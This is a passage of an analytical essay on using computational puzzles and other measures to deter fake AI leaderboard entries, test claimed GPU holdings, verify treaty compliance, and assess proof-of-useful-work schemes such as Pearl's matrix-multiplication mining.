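### Paying in computation

A host that can't recognise every copy can still require submitters to do some computation for each one, as proof-of-work was meant to require of people sending junk email. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) suggested several puzzles for senders to solve. One was to find a square root modulo a large prime, meaning a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by that prime. For a prime with 1,000 binary digits, this takes on the order of 1,000 multiplications, and checking the answer takes one.

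Their scheme relied on a central authority with a secret key, which Back's Hashcash does not need. A Hashcash solution has to include the recipient's address and the time, so a spammer can't use the same solution for two recipients, and a recipient can reject one it has already seen. A leaderboard could prevent reuse in the same way by making submitters include the hash of their submission record in the puzzle.

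Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and allowed another $1 a day for the spammer's pay. At 0.1 cents a message, a price spammers had once charged, 2,000 messages would bring in that $2. To limit a computer to 2,000 messages a day, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

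The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, so this limit seemed to leave honest users a margin of 33 times their normal use. But spammers would buy fast machines, while other people would use the ones they had. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, by Dwork, Andrew Goldberg and Naor (2003), had narrowed the gap with a puzzle whose solving time depends on memory speed, which varies less between machines than processor speed does. The puzzle took only about four times as long on a 233 MHz set-top box as on a 3.06 GHz workstation, but that difference still reduced the margin from 33 to eight.

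Spammers could also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million, reducing spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail would mean limiting each computer to 250 messages a day. Each puzzle would then have to take nearly six minutes, and the margin would fall to about four.

Honest people vary by more than that. Laurie and Clayton studied one day of records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Although 93.5% sent fewer than 60 messages, 1.56% sent more than four times that number and 0.62% more than eight times. The problem is worse for people who switch on their computers only to send mail, because they have less time to solve puzzles. On an hourly basis, the puzzles would have obstructed 13% or 5% of legitimate users, depending on the limit.

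Back objected that a system could require a puzzle only when a sender first contacts someone. Laurie replied on a mailing list, in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), that the calculation was meant to test puzzles on their own and that such additions would bring complications. *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) works out one such addition, in which new senders solve a hard puzzle and senders with a clean record solve an easy one until somebody catches them sending spam. Liu argues that this would work even if spammers' costs were ten or twenty times lower than everyone else's.

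Liu's scheme makes newcomers pay the most. The justification is a security company's estimate that over 95% of messages from previously unseen addresses were malicious. Nothing suggests that newcomers to AI leaderboards are nearly as dishonest, so the same rule would mostly charge honest people there. It would also make established accounts worth buying or stealing.

### The price of a puzzle

To price a puzzle, a host needs to know how fast submitters can compute hashes and what the hardware costs. Assume that an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, computes 10 billion hashes a second. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, found that renting one on the marketplace vast.ai cost a median of $0.34 an hour at the end of May 2026, and $0.16 at the cheapest. A puzzle that requires k binary zeros takes 2^k hashes on average, so the expected cost is

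2^k ÷ 10^10 ÷ 3,600 × the hourly price.

| Zeros required | Average time on one GPU | Cost at $0.34 an hour | Cost at $0.16 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 110 seconds | $0.01 | $0.005 |
| 50 | 31 hours | $10.63 | $5.00 |
| 57 | 167 days | $1,361 | $640 |

A puzzle that costs as much as a $1,000 evaluation therefore needs about 57 zeros. Each additional zero doubles the cost, so a host can't set it to exactly $1,000 by changing only the number of zeros. For the same money, a submitter can rent 1,000 GPUs and expect to finish in about four hours instead of 167 days.

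The puzzle's price would change after the host set it. Basu reports that rents for cheaper GPUs on vast.ai rose 38% in two weeks in May 2026, after a cryptocurrency's mining software came out. The same puzzle would then have cost 38% more. Specialised chips would lower the price. A chip that computed hashes at a thousandth of the cost would reduce the $1,361 puzzle to $1.36 for its owner, while a student with one gaming card would still need 167 days to solve it.

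Even at a stable price, the puzzle doesn't make fabrication less attractive than honest work, because it adds the same cost to both. If the puzzle costs P, an honest submitter pays H + P and a fabricator pays F + P. With H at $1,000, F at $1 and P at $1,361, the honest entry costs $2,361 and the fake costs $1,362. The fabricator saves $999, the same as without the puzzle.

Komargodski and Weinstein make the same point about running a puzzle alongside a real task. If the task takes one unit of work and the puzzle takes c, an honest participant does 1 + c units and a cheat who skips the task does c. When the puzzle takes ten times as much work as the task, the cheat saves only an eleventh of the honest participant's work, but the honest participant does eleven times as much work as the task alone requires.

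The puzzle does deter people who are choosing between submitting and not submitting. Someone who would gain $5 from each of 10,000 junk entries has no reason to pay $10.63 for each. Puzzles suited the fight against spam for the same reason, since each message earned a fraction of a cent. But a company that wants the top place on a leaderboard needs only one successful entry, which may be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

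### Fees, deposits, limits and identity checks

A fee has the same weakness as a puzzle, since it burdens honest and dishonest entrants equally, but the money goes to the host instead of being spent on hashing. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes charging submitters for the computing needed to test their models, and argues that a small laboratory would then compete on equal terms with a large company. That may be true if a test costs $50, but a fee of thousands of dollars per entry would exclude many universities and independent developers unless someone subsidised them.

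Fees also give the host a reason to please its customers. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that organisations that sell access to their benchmarks or offer consulting may come to favour paying clients. A fee that covers only costs would reduce this risk, and so would publishing who paid.

A refundable deposit costs cheats more than honest submitters, provided that someone can tell false entries from honest ones. Suppose a host holds $1,000 for 30 days. At 5% annual interest, this costs an honest submitter about $4. If the host wrongly judges one honest entry in 100 to be false, honest submitters also lose an average of $10 per entry in forfeited deposits. A cheat loses the full $1,000 if caught and only the interest otherwise, so the deterrent depends on the audit rate. Deposits also exclude people who can't spare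 the money for a month. A host that keeps forfeited deposits would profit from judging entries false, so the money should go to someone else.

Rate limits are a small burden on honest submitters, but they apply per account, and a cheater can open many accounts. If each account is allowed three entries per quarter, someone who wants to submit 27 needs either nine accounts or more than two years with one account. If an account requires only an email address, opening the extra accounts adds a few minutes of work.

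Verifying entrants' identities makes extra accounts expensive. The host might ask for company registration papers or a personal identity document, and treat companies under common ownership as one entrant. Verification also makes a ban harder to evade, because the entrant can't return under a new name. A large company could still enter through a contractor or a friendly start-up. Verification excludes people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee testing a competitor's model without permission, and people without papers the host recognises. A host could let them enter under a pseudonym if they pay a deposit.

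The table compares these measures for someone with one honest entry and someone who wants 27 tries. The amounts are illustrative.

| Measure | One honest entry | 27 entries by one party | Who may be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with 57 zeros | $1,361 | About $36,700 | People without cheap hardware |
| Fee of $200 | $200 | $5,400 | People without a budget |
| Deposit of $1,000 for 30 days | About $14, including wrongful losses | $27,000 held by the host, most or all of it returned if nobody finds a fake | People without spare cash |
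| Three entries per account each quarter | Nothing | Nine accounts | Honest teams that need many tests |
| Verified identity | Time and loss of privacy | Nine real or borrowed identities, if combined with the limit above | Anonymous and undocumented entrants |

Identity checks and rate limits each do little against bulk entries alone, so a host that can check identities gets the most from using both. A puzzle is most useful where identity checks are impossible and the main problem is a flood of nearly worthless submissions. Requiring around 40 zeros would slow down a script without noticeably burdening anyone with a GPU.

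### The best of 27

Repeated entries can mislead even if every score is genuine. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh, Nan and colleagues, criticised the site for letting some companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. The study counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

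LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the study's conclusions. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024 and that other developers were free to submit more models. It also said that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases, so a company can't just report the highest score it got in testing.

If all 27 versions are equally good and their scores are independent, the highest score will, by chance, be about two standard errors above the true value on average. On a 1,000-question test where each version's true accuracy is 80%, one standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the best version would appear to score about 82.5%.

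The real effect may be smaller. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the highest score partly selects for a better model, which is a legitimate use of testing. Similar models' scores on the same questions also tend to be correlated, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces the expected inflation from two standard errors to one.

Limiting the number of entries reduces score inflation only slowly. The best of ten equally good entries scores about 1.5 standard errors too high, and the best of three about 0.85, so cutting the number from 27 to three leaves over 40% of the inflation. Fees are no better suited to reducing it. Even the 57-zero puzzle would add only about $36,700 to the cost of 27 attempts, which is little compared with what companies reportedly spend on top scores, while a university group with one model would have to pay $1,361.

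Choosing the model with one set of results and publishing its score from another is more effective. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, does something similar. According to Truong and colleagues, competitors see their scores on one set of data during development, but the final ranking uses a hidden set. Luck will have helped the model that won on the first set, but that model is no more likely than the others to be lucky on the second.

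LMArena scores only the released model, which removes the inflation if the score counts only votes cast after the developer chose that version. If it also counts earlier votes, some inflation remains. Suppose the chosen version received 3,000 votes during private testing and 12,000 afterwards. A simple average of all 15,000 would keep a fifth of the original inflation. The host could also publish the number of private versions, so that readers could judge how much choosing among them might have inflated the score.

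A fresh score costs little on Chatbot Arena because new votes arrive anyway, but on PaperBench it would cost about another $9,500. Rerunning the same tasks would correct only for chance variation in the agent's behavior between runs. If the chosen version did well because the tasks happened to suit it, the host would also need new tasks.

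## Testing whether the claimed chips exist

Computational puzzles work much better for testing claims about computing power than for deterring false leaderboard entries, where they demand as much computation from honest submitters as from cheats. If an operator says it has 1,000 GPUs ready for use, a checker can send 1,000 puzzles that each take such a GPU three minutes, and count the answers that come back in time. Nobody knows how to answer without doing the computation, so the operator has to find about as much computing power as it claimed, at least while the test lasts. Checking the answers takes a fraction of a second.

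### io.net's hourly puzzle

io.net, the GPU marketplace that fake devices flooded in 2024, tests each supplier's device once an hour:

1. The device downloads a new hash puzzle.
2. io.net's software checks that the device has as much graphics memory as the supplier reported.
3. The device searches for a solution and has to send it in before a time limit.
4. io.net checks the solution and labels the device as verified or failed.

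The memory check matters because two GPUs can hash at similar speeds even when one has far less memory, and a customer with a large model needs the memory. A GPU can also fail the test because another job is using the memory the test needs.

io.net tells suppliers to expect this load for no more than 15 minutes an hour. At that limit, the test uses a quarter of the device's time, or six hours a day. For an RTX 3090 at the median rent of $0.34 an hour, six hours are worth about $2 a day, or $62 a month. A supplier whose GPU would otherwise sit idle loses only the electricity.

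io.net also warns that a correctly configured device will occasionally run out of time, because finding a solution depends on luck. If a GPU needs m minutes on average, the chance that it is still searching after T minutes is e^(−T/m). Suppose the average is three minutes and the limit is 15. An honest GPU then fails 0.7% of its tests, or about one a week. But a GPU with a quarter of the speed, which needs 12 minutes on average, still passes 71% of the time. A single puzzle with a generous limit is therefore a poor test of speed.

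The checker can reduce the role of luck by sending 100 puzzles, each a hundredth as hard. The total time still averages three minutes but varies much less, so the checker can cut the limit to four minutes. A GPU as fast as claimed fails about one test in 1,000, and a GPU half as fast passes fewer than one in 10,000.

### One GPU under four names

Suppose a supplier registers one GPU under four names, and the checker uses the 100-puzzle test. If the checker tests the four devices at 12:00, 12:15, 12:30 and 12:45, the GPU answers for each in turn and all four pass. If the checker tests all four at 12:00, the GPU has four minutes to do 12 minutes of work. It can finish only one set of puzzles in that time, so the other three devices fail.

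Even if four devices have to start their puzzles at the same time, a loose time limit would let one GPU solve all four in turn. If each puzzle takes three minutes on average and the limit is 15 minutes, that GPU would finish in time in about 73% of tests. The puzzles also have to differ, for example by including each device's name, or one solution would work for all four.

A marketplace can test only the devices listed on it, so a supplier can list the same GPU on two marketplaces and pass both tests, unless the marketplaces agree to test at the same moment.

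Rented hardware can also pass. At the median prices that Basu recorded in May 2026, renting 1,000 RTX 3090s for an hour would cost $340, and renting 1,000 H100s, a data-centre GPU, would cost $4,180. An operator that knows the date of an annual test could rent the GPUs for an hour each year and own none. If the test comes without warning and lasts only a few minutes, the operator has no time to find GPUs after it starts. It would have to keep 1,000 RTX 3090s on hire, at about $248,000 a month, which would make its claim that they are available true.

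Surprise tests can also be much shorter than io.net's. Ten 30-second tests at random times would take five minutes a day instead of up to six hours. An operator that has the chips only half the time would have about a one in 1,000 chance of passing all ten. Honest operators' devices will miss some tests because of power cuts or customers' jobs, so a checker should look at the pass rate over several weeks before accusing anyone.

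None of these measures shows that a GPU solved the puzzle. A specialised chip that hashes as fast as 1,000 GPUs could solve the puzzles for 1,000 GPUs that don't exist. To prevent this, a checker can look for physical signs of a particular GPU or use a puzzle better suited to AI chips than to any other hardware.

### Recognising a particular GPU

A GPU contains many small processors at different distances from its memory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how many clock cycles each processor takes to read from different parts of the memory. The table of timings serves as a fingerprint of the chip. A customer can run the measuring program on a rented machine without special access or the manufacturer's signing keys. The program puts hashes of its code, its settings and a summary of the timings into a certificate, which others can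 check without a GPU. Earlier GPU validation methods repeat random parts of a computation to check the results, but Alpay and Alpay note that this doesn't identify the machine that produced them.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. On an RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours, the timings typically varied by only 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average. The timings also distinguished this card from an RTX PRO 6000 every time. This was an easy test because they are different products, with 170 and 188 processors respectively. Someone who presents one GPU as ten will claim ten of the same model, so a checker needs to know whether ten real RTX 5090s have distinguishable timings. Alpay and Alpay didn't test two cards of the same model, and rely on earlier research for the claim that such cards differ.

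There is better evidence that timings reveal the type of GPU. The B200, one of Nvidia's most expensive chips, consists of two pieces of silicon with 74 active processors each, and reading across the join takes 30 extra cycles. The H200 has a similar split between two groups of 66, and the older V100 has none. A provider that charges for a B200 but supplies a V100 would have to imitate the B200's timing pattern.

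The certificate can also include evidence of location. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so a machine that replies within 0.79 milliseconds is at most 79 km away. An operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so only a fast reply is good evidence of location. Using measurements from 169 points on the internet, Alpay and Alpay placed the B200 within 44 km of the data centre its provider named, and ruled out 11 false locations. For a machine in Bulgaria, they had usable measurements to only 30 points, and Reykjavik fitted the timings as well as Sofia.

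Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the method is not tamper-proof, since a host can cut the power or refuse to run the program. A host that controls the whole machine could also invent the timings before the program hashes them, and the certificate would still look valid. The method is therefore more useful to a customer who suspects a careless or moderately dishonest reseller than to a regulator testing a determined operator.

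### A puzzle made of matrix multiplication

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and AI chips are designed to do this quickly. Komargodski and Weinstein, together with Itamar Schen, turned matrix multiplication into a proof-of-work in a 2025 paper, and the two of them published a revised version in 2026. The claimant chooses two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. They can come from a real AI task. Multiplying them in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications of single numbers. The procedure is as follows:

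1. The checker publishes a fresh random string σ.
2. The claimant hashes σ together with A and B, and uses the result to generate two noise matrices, E and F. This commits the claimant to A and B, because changing either would change the noise.
3. The claimant computes (A + E)(B + F) in small blocks of r rows and r columns, adding each partial result to a running total.
4. The claimant hashes the running totals. It has a valid proof if the hash falls below a target, which the checker sets to make success as rare as it likes.
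5. The claimant subtracts AF + E(B + F), which leaves AB, the product it wanted.

The difficult part is choosing noise that is easy to remove. If E and F were completely random, step 5 would take two more full multiplications. An honest claimant would then do three multiplications, while someone who only wanted the proof would skip step 5 and do one. Komargodski and Weinstein instead make each noise matrix by multiplying a tall, narrow matrix (n × r) by a short, wide one (r × n), so removing the noise takes on the order of n²r operations, far fewer than n³ when r is small.

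This simpler noise creates another shortcut. A cheat could fill A and B with zeros, so that the final product is just EF, which also takes little compute. Step 4 hashes the running totals because the final product doesn't reveal them, even when it is easy to compute.

Komargodski and Weinstein put the total computation at 1 + o(1) times that of an ordinary multiplication, so the relative overhead approaches zero as the matrices grow. By a rough count that leaves out hashing, adding and removing the noise takes about 6n²r extra multiplications, or 6r/n of the original work. Basu's tests used r = 128. At that value, the overhead is 1.9% for n = 40,000, the largest size Komargodski and Weinstein mention for language models, and 19% for n = 4,096. Basu estimates that running a real model alongside the puzzle would slow mining by 10% to 30%.

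Any one block of the noise looks completely random, but the blocks are related because they all come from the same narrow matrices. The puzzle's security depends on Komargodski and Weinstein's conjecture that nobody can use these relationships to compute all the running totals substantially faster than the known methods. They give reasons to believe the conjecture but don't prove it. Someone who found a shortcut could convincingly claim to own more chips than they had.

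The checker verifies a proof by repeating the multiplication. Doing this for every attempt would take far too much computation, but Komargodski and Weinstein point out that only winning attempts need checking. If one attempt in a million wins, checking takes about a millionth of the work. The claimant could also attach a short cryptographic proof that the checker would have accepted the result.

This puzzle is a better test of whether AI chips exist than hashing is. Basu's mining program processed 2.85 million blocks a second on an RTX 3090 and 1,283 on an eight-core server processor, so matching one GPU would take more than 2,000 such processors. But the program processed 10.6 million a second on AMD's MI300X, a data-centre GPU, so someone could pass off one MI300X as three RTX 3090s. The test measures total speed, so the checker can only guess the number of chips without knowing their type.

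### What Pearl's miners multiply

Pearl, a cryptocurrency network, pays miners to solve this puzzle. According to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026), it launched in late April 2026, and Weinstein is co-founder and chief executive of the company behind it. Pearl promotes the idea that one computation can serve both mining and AI. Its partner Together AI, which rents out AI models and computing power, said that GPUs running AI could also produce Pearl's currency, PRL, "at no additional cost".

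Basu's June 2026 preprint examined whether the miners were doing any AI work. He wrote a mining program that multiplies random numbers and contains no AI model. The network's checking software passed all 20 of its proofs at an easy setting. AlphaPool, a group of miners who share their rewards, then accepted 44 of its solutions at full difficulty, three from an RTX 3090 and 41 from an MI300X. The abstract also mentions ordinary processors and Apple chips alongside these two, but the results list no accepted solution from either.

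Komargodski and Weinstein say openly that miners choose their own matrices, and they designed the puzzle so that a matrix of zeros takes as long as any other, so the use of random matrices was not a security flaw. Pearl's own sample code also uses random numbers. Random matrices are acceptable for testing whether chips exist, and are a problem only for the claim that mining does something useful.

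To find out what other miners were doing, Basu collected data on 8,012 machines belonging to AlphaPool's 15 most productive members. Judging by their speeds, all the machines could have run AI models. He then searched the most widely used mining program for the names of common AI tools and found none, though he acknowledges that this is not conclusive because a developer can hide or remove names. The program also used at most 3.7 GB of graphics memory, while he estimates that a language model doing multiplications of this size would need 16 to 40 GB. This makes hidden AI work less likely, though a small model could still fit.

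From this evidence, Basu infers that the entire network produces no useful AI computation. The table separates what he observed from what he estimated.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| 44 accepted solutions made from random matrices | Measured |
| 1.2477 PRL earned in about eight hours with the standard mining program | Measured |
| 8,012 machines, all able to run AI models | Machines counted, GPU types estimated from speed |
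| A network equal to 320,000 RTX 3090s | Extrapolated from the network's total speed |
| 112 megawatts of electricity | Extrapolated, at about 350 watts for each of those GPUs |
| $600,000 a year in extra GPU rents | Estimated from price changes on about 2,000 machines |
| No useful AI work anywhere on the network | Inferred from one pool and one mining program |

The last finding goes further than the evidence. AlphaPool had about 21% of the network's computing power, and its biggest members may differ from other miners. A company that attached the puzzle to real AI work might not join a pool. Together AI, for example, offers Google's Gemma model at a discount, which it covers with PRL income. Basu says Together AI runs this model on its own GPUs, separately from the mining network, but he did not measure those GPUs. His evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the most widely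 used mining program appears to do no AI work and that the network pays for its results anyway.

Basu's profit figures are inconsistent. His original abstract, dated 3 June, used a price of $0.21 per PRL and found that mining lost between 54% and 72% on every type of GPU. The later version uses $0.76 and gives results from a 1% loss on an RTX 3090 to a 67% profit on the cheaper RTX 3060 Ti. But it still reports a loss of $5.44 from the eight-hour run, which is correct only at the old price. At $0.76, the loss would be about $4.75. The 1% loss is also based on renting an RTX 3090 for $0.20 an hour. At the median rent of $0.34 in his data, the loss would be 42%.

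Basu's estimate that miners across the whole network roughly break even assumes 800 blocks (batches of transactions that earn a reward) a day. *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力* (方, 2026) reports a target of one block every 194 seconds, or about 445 a day. At that rate, the network's income would cover less than 60% of the costs Basu estimates. Blocks can arrive faster than the target when many miners join at once, so both numbers may be right.

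Basu puts the launch in about March and links it to a gradual rise in the use of RTX 3090s on a rental site, from 57% to 77%. 方 gives the launch date as 27 April, in line with Tom's Hardware. If the later date is right, any part of the rise before then needs another explanation. The sharper rise after the public release of a mining program on 15 May is better evidence that mining pushed up demand, whichever launch date is right.

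Pearl does not appear to have published a reply. Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* summarises the study and includes no comment from the company. No later independent measurement appears to exist. In late September, 方 wrote, without naming the analyses, that early analyses showed most of the network's computing power still going to unpaid work. These may include Basu's. The price of PRL had passed $1.60 by then, which would make mining random numbers more profitable unless the number of miners rose to match.

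Pearl could try to reject matrices that don't look like part of a model. In Basu's random matrices, which contain whole numbers from −64 to 64, about 22% of the entries had an absolute value above 50, compared with 0.8% in matrices he made to resemble a model's weights. But when he drew the random numbers from a bell curve, which took almost no extra work, the share fell to 0.5%. A stricter test might catch this version, but miners could then adjust their numbers again. Accepting only matrices from paying customers would be more reliable, but Pearl would need enough customers to keep the miners busy.

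### Proof that chips are busy mining

A mining proof could also help enforce a treaty on AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries could check that data centres are not secretly training large models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator who says some of its chips are mining cryptocurrency could support the claim with the solutions those chips find, and they rate this method as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors could then subtract the computation used for mining from the total the chips could have performed, as part of a wider compute accounting.

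Inspectors could detect a small diversion of GPUs by counting solutions. 1,000 GPUs, each computing 10 billion hashes a second, would find about 786,000 solutions a day to a puzzle with 40 zeros. This total would typically vary by about 900 by chance. If the operator moved ten of the GPUs to other work, the total would fall by about 7,900, far more than chance could explain.

But the operator could buy a few specialised hashing chips to produce all 786,000 solutions and use the declared GPUs to train a model. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheaters are well-funded governments, for which such chips would be a small expense.

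A matrix puzzle would make this substitution more expensive, since the operator would need other chips that are good at AI arithmetic. But Pearl's version lets miners choose their own matrices, so an operator could use matrices from a real AI task and submit the resulting proofs as evidence that it was only mining. Pearl's original puzzle uses small whole numbers, which suit running a finished model better than training one. However, 方 reports that in September 2026 Pearl announced a version for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that some developers also use for training.

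A treaty inspectorate could close this loophole by generating the matrices itself from a public random value. The operator could then do nothing useful with the multiplications. That would remove the feature that Pearl advertises to miners, but an inspector would have to remove it to rule out training. Even then, the operator could mine with AI chips at an undeclared site while the declared chips train a model.

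### Ownership and the time between tests

Passing a well-timed test shows that the claimant had access to a certain amount of computing power for a few minutes. Frequent surprise tests show that it was available for most of the day, but not how it was used. An idle GPU passes, and so does one that pauses a forbidden training run for 30 seconds to solve the test problem. The pause slows the run slightly and can't be detected from the solution.

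The test also doesn't show who owns the hardware. To check this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors check the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips at every stage from the factory to destruction. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to see whether anyone removes any. Document checks and chip counts can miss a dummy server with a real serial number, which would fail a puzzle because it can't compute anything.

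An inspector on site can combine the two approaches by picking machines at random, checking their serial numbers and giving each one a puzzle to solve. The inspector unplugs each machine's network cables first, so that no computer elsewhere can solve the puzzle for it.

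## Why most AI workloads have no cheap check

Puzzles can test whether chips exist because confirming an answer takes so little computation. Evaluations would be easier to check if running a model on a test also left evidence that anyone could confirm in a second. In 1992, Dwork and Naor hoped for something similar, a puzzle whose solution "serves some additional purpose" besides deterring junk email (quoted in Komargodski and Weinstein). Cryptocurrency designers call this proof of useful work, and have looked for it for years because Bitcoin's miners use so much electricity on hashes that nobody needs. In 2019, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought proof of useful work was "probably not feasible".

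### Four conditions

Hoffmann (2022), in *Challenges of Proof-of-Useful-Work (PoUW)*, and Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, give overlapping lists of what makes a hash puzzle work. For someone judging AI claims, they come down to four conditions:

1. The difficulty is adjustable, so the checker can decide how much computation an answer will take on average.
2. Each instance is fresh. It includes something the claimant couldn't have known earlier, which rules out stored answers.
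3. Nobody knows a shortcut that takes much less computation than the standard method.
4. Checking an answer takes far less computation than finding it.

The table applies these conditions to hashing and to three kinds of AI work.

| Workload | Adjustable difficulty | Fresh instances | Shortcuts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Yes, by changing the number of zeros | Yes | None known | One hash |
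| Running a model on a fixed test set | Only by adding questions | No | Copying the answers or running a smaller model | Run it again |
| Training a model | Yes for the number of steps, no for the accuracy reached | Partly, if the checker assigns the random numbers | Starting from a model that already exists | Train it again |
| An audit graded by people | Only by adding material | Partly, if the material is new | Skimming or skipping the material | Judge it again |

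Everyone who takes a fixed test answers the same questions, so a cheat can reuse old answers. Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo (2026), in *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies*, warn that operators paid to run models could return saved results and charge for the full computation. They also point out that running a model, unlike solving a hash puzzle, is not a search for an answer that meets a simple condition, and argue that quantum computers therefore wouldn't speed up AI work as they would a hash search. One of their remedies for cheating is to send the same request to several machines and accept the majority answer, which takes several times as much computation as the original run.

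In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish schemes that verify training by checking its steps from schemes that check the finished model's accuracy. They know of no way to confirm the steps more efficiently than training the model again. Measuring accuracy takes much less computation, but nobody can reliably predict how much computation a given accuracy will require, or whether it is attainable. The claimant may also already have a suitable model. Zhao and colleagues describe an attack in which someone submits a training problem they have already solved and collects the reward. Their own scheme lets some cheating go undetected but aims to make it unprofitable.

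Human judgement is even harder to check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The paper cites proofs that no efficient check exists for arbitrary computations that consult an oracle. For example, if a verdict depends on 500 human judgements and changing any one of them could reverse it, a checker who skips one has no other way to learn what it should have been.

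### Where useful work fell short

Hoffmann examined three designs for useful mining and concluded that checking was their shared weakness. In Primecoin, launched in 2013, miners must find chains of prime numbers in which each is nearly double the one before, such as 41, 83 and 167. Each chain's starting point has to fit the previous block's hash, so miners can't prepare chains in advance. Quick tests show whether the numbers are almost certainly prime. Primecoin roughly meets all four conditions, but few people need chains of primes.

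The other two designs used work with more obvious value. Coinami proposed matching fragments of DNA to a reference genome, and depended on central authorities to hand out the tasks and check the results. CoinAI proposed training neural networks to a required accuracy, but didn't specify who would test the models. If every participant tested them, each would have to download every submitted model, some of them many gigabytes. Zhao and colleagues summarize Hoffmann's survey as showing that more useful work brings more challenges.

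Three examples can't prove that useful work is impossible, and Hoffmann doesn't claim they do. He expects mathematical problems to suit mining best because many already have fast checks. *Optimization-based Proof of Useful Work* (2024) makes a similar case for optimisation problems, such as planning delivery routes. Anyone can add up the distances to confirm that a route through 50 towns is shorter than 3,000 km, but it is generally much harder to confirm that no shorter route exists.

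Dikshit, Emami and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a larger review of proof of useful work. They examined more than 50 designs and found recurring shortcomings. They conclude that the value of the useful output adds nothing to the security budget, which is roughly what protects a network from takeover.

Critics have made a stronger objection, that attackers could sell the useful output and so attack almost for free. Pass, who wrote his reply while consulting for Pearl Research Labs, the company behind the matrix-multiplying cryptocurrency, argues that competition prevents this. To illustrate his model with simple numbers, suppose a GPU costs $1 an hour and a network pays its miners $300 an hour in total. If mining produces no useful output, miners join until 300 GPUs are running and nobody makes a profit. An attacker needs half that mining power, or 150 GPUs, which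 cost $150 an hour.

Now suppose each GPU can mine and run models at once, doing each at 1/1.3 of its normal speed, and that an hour's worth of model use sells for $1. Miners recover 77 cents of every dollar they spend, so more of them join, until the network has the mining power of 1,000 GPUs. The attacker needs the mining power of 500 GPUs, which takes 650 GPUs doing both jobs. The attacker spends $650 an hour on them and earns back $500, so the attack still costs $150 an hour.

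Pass therefore agrees with Dikshit and colleagues more than their papers' titles suggest. In this example, usefulness doesn't change the cost of an attack. A leaderboard would be worse off than a cryptocurrency, though, because its puzzle doesn't become harder when more people join. If a host replaced a $1,361 hash puzzle with useful work on the same terms, a bulk submitter would pay only about $314 after selling the output.

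Selling useful work also allows self-dealing when accounts are free, because a miner can open a second account and buy from itself. Demirel (2026), in *Proof of Demand Is Not Proof of Work*, considers receipts for useful computation suitable for payments and collateral, but not for deciding who adds the next block.

### Mining by running a model

The most direct reply to Hoffmann is to turn running a model into a puzzle. Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, propose a network in which miners answer users' requests with one shared public model:

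1. A miner picks a waiting request at random.
2. The miner derives random numbers from the previous block and its own secret key, and feeds them into the model along with the request.
3. It encrypts the answer for the user and computes a hash that includes the encrypted answer.
4. If the hash falls below a target, the miner wins the right to add the next block. Otherwise it takes another request and uses the last encrypted answer to derive new random numbers.
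5. The winner publishes a zero-knowledge proof for each answer, showing that the model produced it.

The target adjusts the difficulty, the random numbers keep each request fresh, and the proof lets others check the answer without running the model. The remaining condition, which Wong and colleagues call computational independence, is the assumption that even someone who prepared in advance can't compute the answer in substantially fewer sequential steps than an honest miner.

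Wong and colleagues give a formal argument for image generators that add fresh noise at every step, but they rely on experiments for language models. When they added slight noise to the input of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, its answers to identical prompts differed after five tokens (word fragments) more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence that a cheat couldn't reuse a stored answer, but it doesn't rule out a faster way to compute a new one. They acknowledge that a proof for language models remains an open question.

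They also report that only 0.7% of the work is wasted, but they count making the proof as useful work, on the grounds that customers value proof that an answer is genuine. They cite another system that takes 73.9 seconds on a data-centre GPU to run and prove a model with 125 million weights. Nearly all that time must go to the proof, since such a small model normally runs in a fraction of a second. The proof makes V small by making H much larger. If customers would have accepted the answer without a proof, most of the work is overhead.

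Miners may also answer the same request twice. In simulations with a five-minute target, duplicates wasted about 40% of the work when there were two requests per miner, and less than 2% when there were 100.

Unlike Pearl's puzzle, which accepts any matrices, the design would show which model produced the answer. But the model has to be public, and the largest public models have thousands of times as many weights as the one that was timed.

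### A cheap check for multiplication

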